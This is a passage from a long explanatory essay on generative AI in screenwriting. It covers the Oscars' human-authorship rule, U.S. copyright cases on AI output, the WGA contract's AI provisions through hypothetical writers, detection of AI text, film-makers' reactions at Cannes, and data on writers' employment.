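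### "Human-authored" at the Oscars

The Cannes regulations don't mention AI, but the Oscar rules address its use in scripts. Under a new condition in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' press release *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), screenplays in the writing categories "must be human-authored to be eligible". The Academy also reserves the right to request more information about how a film used generative AI and about its human authorship.

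This is stricter than the previous year's approach. Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Voters could differ on that question of degree, but eligibility is yes or no, so somebody at the Academy may now have to decide how much human involvement a script needs to count as human-authored.

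The Academy's announcement doesn't define "human-authored." A person who writes every line after asking a model about police ranks is surely the author, and a person who types one sentence into a model and submits the result surely isn't. It is less clear whether the term covers a writer who keeps a third of a model's dialogue, or one who writes all the dialogue for a plot that a model devised. It could mean that a person composed all of the words, most of them, or enough to count as the author in the ordinary sense, and whether these scripts qualify depends on which meaning applies. The Academy also doesn't explain whether a WGA credit is sufficient proof.

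The Academy's rule for actors is stricter than its rule for writers. A role must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", which suggests that film-makers must be able to show this. The announcement applies the word "demonstrably" to acting but not to writing. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, applied it to scripts as well in its account of the rules, which made the writing rule seem stricter than it does in the Academy's wording.

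According to the same account, the Academy hasn't banned AI from film-making, and its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, wants humans "at the centre of the creative process". So Cirrincione's or Soderbergh's AI images would not disqualify a script that either man had written himself. The first feature scripts under the new rule have only just come in, since the final deadline for general entries was November 12, 2026.

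### What copyright protects

American copyright protects expression, such as the particular words of a scene, and leaves ideas free for anyone to use. It covers Ann's three pages about the photograph lying face down on the desk, but not the idea of two sisters identifying their father's body.

The U.S. Copyright Office applied this distinction to AI in January 2025. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* concludes that prompts alone don't make the user the author of the output, at least with the technology then generally available. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them. The same prompt can produce quite different results, which suggests that the user isn't controlling the expression. Revising the prompt many times amounts to more attempts, and picking the best result doesn't make the user its author.

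People keep the rights in whatever they contribute themselves. If a writer feeds a model a page of dialogue and the dialogue is still recognizable in the output, that part is protected. Copyright also covers a person's creative changes to AI text and creative arrangement of it. Brainstorming with a model doesn't endanger the copyright in what the person then writes. The U.S. Copyright Office decides each case individually, and applicants must disclose any AI-generated content that is more than trivial. In 2023, it registered the text and arrangement of Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual images, which were made with the image generator Midjourney.

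Courts have confirmed that copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed. It relied on the wording of the copyright statute, which, for example, measures the length of protection by the author's life. Thaler objected that companies can be authors too. The court replied that the law merely treats an employer as the author of what its human employees create. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

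*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is less useful for judging a screenwriter, because a screenwriter is unlikely to name ChatGPT as the author of a script. Screenwriters would name themselves, as Jason Allen did with a picture he made in Midjourney. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains his argument that more than 600 prompts show plenty of originality and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. He relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case that recognized a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde.

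The comparison with a camera has some force, since a camera also records things the photographer never thought about. But Wilde's photographer arranged the pose, costume and light and could roughly foresee the picture, while Allen had to ask Midjourney for an image and wait to see it. The Copyright Office told the court in January 2026 that Allen was claiming authorship of expression that Midjourney had created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a law firm's blog post, described the case as still pending in late May, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. If Allen wins, a writer who spends weeks directing a model would have a better claim to the result, but one who typed a single line would gain very little.

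Screenwriters seldom own their scripts. A script that a studio commissions is normally a "work made for hire", so the studio is its legal author, even if Rogen wrote every word. The practical question for such a script is therefore how much of it the studio can stop others from copying.

### Carla's assignment and Dev's secret

Suppose a studio uses a model to generate a feature script about the two sisters from the coroner's office. It hires Carla, who replaced every line of a model's draft in the earlier example, to rewrite the script, and tells her that a model generated it. Over three months she again replaces every line, but she keeps the model's plot, in which the sisters discover that their father had a second family.

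Since May 2026, the minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, has been $57,500 on a high-budget feature, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. The studio can't use that rate for Carla. Under an example in Article 72 that matches her case almost exactly, she gets at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a payment for writers who have no assigned material. She also counts as the first writer when the guild determines credit. If the studio later hires someone to rewrite her script, that person gets a rewrite fee, and the guild has to take Carla's script into account.

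Carla's script is probably eligible for an Oscar, because a human wrote all of the current version. But if the Academy asked, she would have to admit that a model invented the second family, the main turn of the story, and the rule doesn't settle whether that affects eligibility.

The studio owns the copyright in Carla's dialogue and scenes. Protection is weaker for the parts of the plot that survive from the model's draft. Anybody can use the idea of a father's secret family, but a detailed sequence of events can be protected if a person invents it. This sequence came from the model's draft, so a rival could probably copy it as long as they avoided what Carla had added.

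Dev gets a different job at the same studio, writing an original thriller. He gives a chatbot the premise, changes a few names in the script it produces, waits seven weeks to avoid suspicion and delivers it as his own. He hasn't asked for consent, so he has broken the contract. If nobody finds out, he receives his full fee and his credit.

If somebody does find out, Dev's position is poor but not entirely clear. The sentence under which AI text counts as literary material applies only when the company has consented, so the studio could argue that Dev delivered no literary material and owes back his fee. Article 72 doesn't specify a penalty, so the outcome would depend on arbitration and on his individual contract. Writers usually guarantee in these contracts that their work is original.

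Dev's script isn't human-authored on any sensible reading, so it can't properly compete for a writing Oscar. The studio has a bigger problem, because it has paid for a script whose words it mostly can't protect. It doesn't know this, so it will register the script without mentioning AI. Copyright would still cover the finished film's human contributions, such as the camerawork and the music, but another producer could reshoot much of Dev's dialogue with a different cast.

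### Where the rules disagree with Rogen

If Dev had asked first and the studio had agreed, he would have been a writer under the MBA. The table compares the four writers from the earlier example, assuming they all have their company's consent.

| Writer | Rogen's test | WGA contract | Oscar rule | Copyright protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (research) | Writing | Writer | Eligible | The whole scene |
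| Ben (notes) | Writing | Writer | Eligible | The whole scene |
| Carla (rewrites an AI draft) | Unclear | Writer | Probably eligible | What she wrote |
| Dev (submits AI text) | Not writing | Writer | Almost certainly not eligible | Little or nothing |

The guild was negotiating with employers who might use AI to cut writers' pay. A rule that made writers prove how much they had composed would have given those employers an excuse to pay less, so the lack of one doesn't mean the guild endorses Dev. Rogen was talking about what writers choose to do on their own, which Article 72 mostly leaves to them and the company. But a studio has little reason to give Dev consent, because it would be paying full price for a script it couldn't protect by copyright. Article 72 expressly lets a company refuse a use of AI that could harm the copyright.

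Without consent, the contract is stricter than Rogen's remarks. Its requirement to ask has no exception for research, so Ann would need permission even to ask a chatbot what happens at a coroner's office. Rogen's sentence doesn't condemn her for that, and in June he said he could understand why a writer who works alone might want to talk to ChatGPT. Probably few writers ask permission every time they do.

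Copyright law comes closest to Rogen's "you're not writing", since it also depends on who determined the words. But going through a process doesn't earn copyright. Allen used 600 prompts, which must have been a long and probably tedious process, and the Copyright Office still thinks he didn't create the picture. A writer who spends ten minutes on a terrible scene owns the copyright as soon as it's written, unless a studio owns it.

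None of these rules applies to most of the people Rogen was addressing. The MBA covers work for companies that have signed it, and the Academy considers only released films. A beginner who generates a script at home doesn't need anyone's consent, at least until a signatory company wants to buy it and applies its own AI policy to the purchase. Breaking a rule also doesn't settle whether a person should be a writer, since Dev, for example, could write his next script without AI.

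### How anyone would find out

All these rules depend on someone knowing how a script was written, and the finished pages are poor evidence of that. In the test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram caught nearly all the ordinary chatbot prose but hardly any from the fine-tuned models. It would probably catch Dev if he submitted raw chatbot text. A studio can probably require such a check, since Article 72 permits it to require programs that don't generate writing. But a detector only detects AI sentences, and Carla's script no longer has any, so no detector could find the second family.

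A detector can also wrongly flag an honest writer, which is much worse than missing a dishonest one if the result decides a fee or a career. Earlier drafts, dated notes and chat records are better evidence. Somebody could also ask Dev why the detective lies to her brother in the second act. He might have trouble answering, since most of the ChatGPT users in the MIT essay experiment couldn't quote a sentence from their own essays, but a poor memory would be weak grounds for a studio to fire him.

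The guild has a similar difficulty with studios. It asks members to report any AI material they receive, but writers can report only what they recognize or what the company admits. Passing off a whole AI script as human work would be risky for a studio, because it would have to name a writer, who might reveal the truth. AI-written notes are easier to hide, because an executive can paste a draft into a chatbot and email the resulting comments under their own name.

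The Academy has reserved the right to ask questions, but the people answering will want an Oscar and may not know the truth. Dev's producers, for example, would sincerely report that he wrote the script. Most recent arguments about AI in awards films have been over things an audience can see or hear, such as the altered Hungarian speech in *The Brutalist*, which became known because the film's editor discussed it in an interview. A screenwriter who works alone has no colleague who could disclose the use of AI.

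Copyright registration also relies on applicants to be honest about using AI. Allen applied in September 2022 without disclosing that he had used it. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office already knew about his picture because it had won first prize at the Colorado State Fair. If it hadn't won, the Office might well have registered it.

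Lawsuits are a more serious threat, because a court can order people to hand over records. When Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney for copyright infringement, Midjourney demanded information about the studios' own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that in June 2026 a judge ordered the studios to produce some of it but rejected the broader requests. Anyone a studio accused of copying Dev's thriller would have a strong reason to ask for his drafts and chat records, because proof that a chatbot wrote the script could defeat much of the claim. Dev faces less risk of this if the thriller flops, because nobody is likely to copy it.

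## Who agrees with Rogen, who does not, and what is happening to writers' jobs

Contracts, awards rules and copyright law don't settle whether a writer should want AI's help. Film-makers argued about AI throughout the 2026 Cannes festival, and Rogen was among its harshest critics. The Associated Press report in Newsday described a softening tone among many people, and TheWrap found more curiosity than fear. But most of the famous people who sounded friendlier to AI than Rogen were talking about images or the industry in general, and they could have agreed with everything he said about writers.

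### Why directors are more relaxed

Peter Jackson was talking about images when he said he didn't dislike AI at all. "It's no different from other special effects," he said. Soderbergh was defending the AI images in his Lennon documentary. He thought a film-maker with some credibility needed to use AI fully and see how people reacted. "How do you know where the line is until somebody crosses it?" he asked, though he didn't think he had crossed it himself.

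Directors have always had other people make their images. Jackson can give a shot to a program instead of an effects company and still do his own job, but a screenwriter who has a program write the script is no longer doing theirs. So someone can consistently accept AI effects and reject AI scripts, and in June Rogen conceded that AI may help effects artists. That position is also convenient for directors, because the people who might lose work are in other departments.

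Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, came closer to the subject of writing. He told a festival symposium that storytelling was his art and that with AI "it may even be easier to tell stories". His company, Primordial Soup, has released AI-made shorts about the American Revolution, and other film-makers were divided over them. The shorts use AI to put a story on screen, which is a different job from devising the story.

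James Gray, who premiered *Paper Tiger* at the festival, is harder to classify. He called AI "a very helpful tool" in some cases but doubted that it would come close to the human soul even in our children's lifetimes. He wanted young people to study the humanities and read Tolstoy in their spare time. That is close to Leavitt's view that writing changes the writer, though Gray doesn't object to the tool.

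Guillermo del Toro opposed using AI to make art. At a screening of his restored *Pan's Labyrinth*, he complained of being told that resistance is useless and that "art can be done with a fucking app". He was talking about art in general, which presumably includes scripts.

### Whether resistance is futile

Demi Moore, a member of the festival's jury, held the view del Toro was complaining about, at least on resisting AI. When a reporter asked her about AI's effect on the movie business, she called fighting it "a battle that we will lose" and said she preferred to find ways to work with it. The longer quotation in No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* is less optimistic than the headlines, because she also thought the industry was probably not doing enough to protect itself.

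Moore is very likely right that AI will stay in Hollywood, but that is little help to a writer deciding whether to use it. Some directors still shoot on film, decades after digital cameras arrived. Writers have also resisted AI with some success, since their 2023 strike won a contract that stops studios from using AI drafts to cut writers' fees.

The screenwriter Paul Laverty, who wrote *I, Daniel Blake* and sat on the same jury, asked who owns the AI companies. He named the investor Peter Thiel, who in Laverty's view has little interest in equality, and brought up the water that data centers use. Laverty wanted AI to be more transparent and democratic because it was "far too important to leave it to these guys".

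His objection applies to Jackson's special effects as much as to a script. It also applies to a writer who goes through the whole writing process and asks a chatbot only about police ranks, because that writer may still be paying one of these companies. Rogen complained about what writers do, so someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

### Writers for and against

No named screenwriter seems to have replied to Rogen directly. Film Stories' *Seth Rogen takes aim at writers who use AI* welcomed his remark and said it made headlines because "fewer and fewer people are saying it". It also quoted its own writer Ryan Lambie, who is suspicious of how hard technology companies push AI: "Nobody had to be aggressively forced to use typewriters or VCRs." His complaint about AI pop-ups is fair, but companies also advertise good products relentlessly, so a hard sell is poor evidence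 that a product is useless.

Jack Thorne, co-creator of the Netflix drama *Adolescence*, supported Rogen's view in September. He said at a Writers' Guild of Great Britain event that some writers were using AI to cheat, according to *Twórca hitu Netflix nie ma wątpliwości* (Piwoński, 2026), an article on a Polish site. His accusation differs from Rogen's because cheating involves deception. Writers who tell the producer that a model wrote the first draft aren't cheating, even if what they do may not count as writing.

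On December 3, Scott Myers, a screenwriter for 40 years, made the fullest recent attack on AI screenwriting. He criticized Screenburn, the program whose makers promise scripts within hours. It asks the writer questions about character, story and format, then lays out a story arc. *AI-AI-GO!* (Myers, 2026) compares it with Dramatica, a mid-1990s program that turned about 50 yes-or-no answers into a psychological profile of a character.

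Myers responds to both programs by quoting screenwriters on how they work. Tony Gilroy, who wrote *Michael Clayton*, says he writes "50 pages of crap" before he knows what he is doing. Eric Roth, who wrote *Forrest Gump*, says the fun is in "finding out who the people are". Both descriptions fit Leavitt's account of writing as "figuring it out", though some writers plan everything first.

Screenburn's makers reply that the AI is optional and that the writer must agree before it reads any part of a script. One of them, Kriel, called writers' resistance understandable but thought people with a "technical skill" had to keep up with technology. The phrase infuriated Myers. Fitting a story to a phone serial with a cliffhanger every two minutes probably is a technical skill, but that's an odd term for deciding why a character lied to her father.

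The best-known screenwriter on the other side is Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*. In January 2025, more than a year before Rogen's interview, he posted that AI was smarter than he was and "has better ideas", as Stanton (2025) reported for Fox News. He had asked ChatGPT for film ideas in the style of about a dozen directors, including himself, and found every idea good and original. He asked why writers should "sit around for months searching for a good idea" when AI could supply one in seconds. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* reproduces these posts.

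Schrader also gave ChatGPT an old script and preferred its notes to any he had received from a film executive, according to Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood*. He was still experimenting in May 2026, but called ChatGPT's idea for a Paul Schrader film only "not bad", according to StreamingMeme's *Paul Schrader says ChatGPT drafted a film idea in his style* (2026).

Schrader's evidence refutes the claim that AI has nothing to offer a writer, since he is an experienced writer who tried it and found it useful. It is weaker evidence that AI can be original, because an idea for a Schrader film has to resemble films he has already made. A critic quoted by Movieguide pointed out that ChatGPT could imitate these directors only because they had done the work first, and feared that new writers would never find their own voices.

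Other defenders have a commercial interest. Alan Pao, who runs an AI company for film-makers, told TheWrap that he was testing a screenwriting tool on his own new screenplay and that it mostly gave feedback on what he had written. Ben used a model the same way in the earlier example, so Rogen's criticism doesn't apply to Pao even if we read it strictly.

### A beginner without a Goldberg

Rogen can easily do without AI because he has Goldberg, a staff and people waiting to read his next script. A beginner may not know anyone who would read their first. In June, Rogen advised writers in that position to find a creative community.

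The advice is better than it may sound coming from a rich man. Rogen and Goldberg began *Superbad* as schoolboys, with no staff or money. Members of a writing group laugh, get bored and disagree with one another. They also expect notes in return, and giving notes teaches a beginner to see what is wrong with a script. One member may also be able to hire the others in ten years.

But a group takes time and luck to find. A nurse who works nights and has two children can't meet other writers every Tuesday, and without a chatbot's notes she may realistically get none. Doshi and Hauser's experiment also suggests that people who are less creative on their own benefit most from AI ideas. However, she has more to lose than Rogen if the model writes her scenes, so getting notes on a finished draft would be safer.

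Rogen thinks it has become harder to get a first film made. According to The News International's *Seth Rogen slams today's Hollywood for not taking risks* (2026), he recalled that the studio bought the script of *Superbad*, set a $20 million budget and scheduled the release for August of the following year. He thinks studios would now balk at the casting and worry about the profits. If so, most beginners need a buyer more than another script, and using AI to write faster would mainly give buyers more to read.

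AI video might help beginners more. Kent Sanderson, the head of the distributor Bleecker Street, predicted at Cannes that within a couple of years people would probably be able to make something resembling a Marvel film in their basement. A beginner could then write every word and use AI only for the visual effects, so Rogen's remark about writers wouldn't apply.

The young film-maker Kane Parsons became known as a teenager for horror videos that he posted on YouTube. After his first feature, *Backrooms*, became a surprise hit, he had nothing positive to say about AI in Hollywood, according to TMZ's *'Backrooms' Director Kane Parsons Trashes A.I. Filmmaking* (2026).

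### Disability and second languages

Rogen's line about disliking "a tool that makes me write less" assumes that writing is physically easy. It isn't for a writer with severe arthritis, who may be delighted to type less, or for a dyslexic writer who spends an hour correcting a page that took ten minutes to compose. Disabled people make up under 3% of employed film and television writers, compared with 28.7% of the population, according to the WGA's inclusion report (2025). The true share may be higher, since some writers will have kept a disability private.

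Most help of this kind passes Rogen's test. A writer who dictates a scene and has software correct the spelling still decides everything that happens in it and chooses the words. The objection therefore refutes the headline that anyone who uses AI shouldn't be a writer, but not what Rogen actually said.

Translation is a harder case. Suppose a woman writes a comedy in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English. She has gone through the whole process of writing, but the model has chosen every English word, and in comedy the choice of word is often the joke. If her English is good, she can reject "automobile" where the line needs "car", but otherwise she can't tell whether her rude grandmother character now sounds polite. A human translator would also choose the English words, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't a writer.

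AI tools can't remove every barrier disabled writers face. Better software doesn't help a writer who has a finished script but isn't invited to the meeting, or one who gets the job but may find that the writers' room is up two flights of stairs.

### Whether AI is just another tool

Jackson's comparison of AI to special effects has precedents in film history. Film absorbed sound, color, digital editing and computer animation, though people predicted more than once that such changes would ruin it. Thierry Frémaux made the same point jokingly at Cannes, remarking that he'd heard James Cameron had used special effects in *Avatar*. He also said the festival stood with screenwriters and others whose jobs AI could harm, and called for legislation.

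The history is more reassuring for film than for film workers. Sound helped cinema but badly hurt the musicians who had accompanied silent films. There are also few precedents for writing. The typewriter and the word processor made pages neater and easier to change, and screenwriting programs such as Final Draft formatted the dialogue, but none of them suggested what a character should say next. Dramatica went further, but its users still had to write every scene.

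A language model can also do the writing, so the comparison fits some uses better than others. A writer who uses one to look up a procedure or check for contradictions is using a tool in the old sense. Hiring a ghostwriter is a closer precedent for someone like Dev, who submitted a model-written scene under his own name, and the film industry adapted to ghostwriters long ago too.

### What audiences say they want

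Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) has the most relevant polling. The entertainment-data company asked Americans how comfortable they were with AI in different parts of film and television production and how interested they were in watching movies or shows written with generative AI. The results were published in April 2026 without the sample size or the exact question wording.

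More people were uninterested than interested in AI-written films and shows, and the older generations were the most hostile. Interest fell in every generation between May and November 2025, most of all among Generations X, Z and Alpha.

For each craft, Luminate subtracted the share of people who were uncomfortable with AI from the share who were comfortable with it, which gave +11 percentage points for sound effects, +10 for visual effects, +7 for animation and +2 for dubbing. About a third of people didn't mind either way. Audiences thus roughly share the combined views of Jackson and Rogen, accepting AI in effects but not in scripts. Animation is an exception, and the makers of *Tangles* might not welcome audiences' net comfort with AI there.

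The figures are more than a year old, and no newer poll on AI-written scripts seems to have appeared. People also don't always behave as they tell pollsters they will. When Todasco and Cesare put Claude's name on a short story, the average rating hardly changed. Still, using AI can hurt a public figure. Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many other online creators began to reconsider their own use of AI after the educational YouTuber Hank Green made headlines for his in the summer of 2026.

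### How many writers have work

Rogen told writers who skip the writing process to do something else, but many writers who never skipped it have also had to find other work. In 2025, 27% fewer WGA West members reported any earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report.

Most of that fall came in 2023, the year of the strike, when the number of working writers dropped by 19.5% to 5,501 and their earnings dropped by about 32% to $1.29 billion, as TheWrap reported from the guild's annual figures. By 2025, upfront earnings were 24.5% below their peak. If the counts are comparable, total earnings have partly recovered since the strike, but the number of working writers has kept falling.

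Many writers also depend on residuals between jobs. Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка*, a Russian summary of the guild's July 2026 report, puts streaming residuals at $330.7 million for 2025, down from $346.6 million in 2024. This was their first annual fall since streaming began. Total residuals were $535.5 million, 18% below their 2022 peak after adjusting for inflation.

The WGA's most detailed figures cover television and end in August 2024. The first three columns below come from the guild's employment snapshot, and the last is the number of jobs divided by the number of series.

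| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Writing jobs fell by 42% between the last two seasons, nearly all because there were fewer series. The number of writers per series fell only from 8.7 to 8.0, and it had been slightly lower than that in 2019–20, three years before ChatGPT existed. If studios had been replacing writers with AI, the number per series would probably have fallen noticeably more.

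Jobs at the lowest levels, staff writer and story editor, fell by 46%, compared with 40% at the top. These losses matter for Rogen's advice about community because a writers' room is the best creative community a young television writer can join, and there were far fewer of them.

Film held up better. The number of screenwriters working in the first nine months of the year fell by 15% between 2022 and 2024, and their total earnings fell by 6%. The number of guild-covered films released barely changed, from 198 to 197. This could have happened without AI, because writers finish most scripts long before release, and a studio can also save money by developing fewer scripts that it never films.

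### What is to blame

The guild blames the end of "peak TV", the years when streaming companies ordered far more series than they could profitably show. Meredith Stiehm, then president of the western branch, told NPR that "everybody started retreating" in 2022, before the strike, when Netflix announced that it had lost subscribers (Michigan Public, 2024). In its employment snapshot, the guild also blames the decline of cable and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, but doesn't mention AI.

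The dates support Stiehm. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after the streaming companies had begun to cut back, and the models of 2023 wrote poor scripts. Streaming has hurt writers in Britain in another way. The University of York's *The Screenwriter's Conundrum* (2026), based on interviews with screenwriters there, describes how a single upfront payment is replacing the repeat fees that used to give them some security.

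AI could have done more harm since 2024, and employment across the wider industry keeps falling. American jobs in film and sound recording fell 28%, from 450,000 in July 2022 to 326,000 in May 2026, according to a Guardian article reproduced in *Slop Till You Drop* (Brodner, 2026). The industry lost another 3,600 jobs in June, according to *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026). These totals include camera crews, sound engineers and cinema staff, so they are weak evidence about writers' jobs.

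In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), the economist Joseph Politano counts more than 200,000 American jobs lost across the creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Media employment had previously shrunk this badly only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and this time there was no recession. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but Politano considers its exact share of the losses extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it. They fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.

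Two days later, the news site Futurism covered the same analysis in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The headline's claim about AI may turn out to be right, but the data show the loss and not its cause. To find the cause, a researcher would need to compare similar productions with and without AI, or count the writers per series in 2025 and 2026. Nobody seems to have published either.

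According to the Guardian article, Hollywood workers are now training AI for companies such as Mercor, Micro1 and Handshake because they can't find other jobs.

### What studios do with scripts

No major studio seems to have announced that it uses AI to write scripts. Luminate describes the studios as slow and restrictive with AI in production, with Netflix and Amazon's MGM moving faster than most. Lionsgate has a deal to use Runway's video tools in development and production, but these are better for showing a director what a scene might look like than for writing one. Disney works with Pao's company on storyboards, accounting and scheduling.

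The most likely uses of AI in script development are summaries and coverage. No Film School's *Screenwriter Paul Schrader Makes a Shocking AI Claim* reports that the big agencies use AI for both, though its writer bases this on stories from the industry and doesn't believe that AI coverage determines any real decisions. A synopsis that an assistant passes around can still affect a script's chances if nobody reads the script.

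Screenburn is meant for the writing itself. More than 600 writers and five makers of microdramas, which are short serials for phones, have tried it. Its founders say a well-known streaming showrunner and an established British production company have too, but they can't name either. Myers attributes the secrecy to embarrassment. The founders hope a major studio will one day adopt it for developing stories, which suggests that none has yet.

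Public statements probably understate the use of AI. Scott Mann, whose company Flawless sells AI tools for post-production, told TheWrap at Cannes that many people were reluctant to admit using it. Zack Snyder, who isn't especially keen on the technology, similarly said in September that Hollywood was already using it, according to *Zack Snyder Shares Refreshingly Candid Take On AI in Hollywood* (Redmond, 2026).

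During the 2023 strike, the screenwriter Jonterri Gadson said writers didn't want to become gig workers, "just revising what AI does", according to an Associated Press report republished by Fortune. The contract now makes that arrangement expensive for studios that disclose it. The guild is trying to learn from its members how often it happens anyway. Its western branch has appointed an AI committee, led by board members John Rogers and Deric Hughes, to track what writers encounter at work, according to the guild's magazine, Written By.
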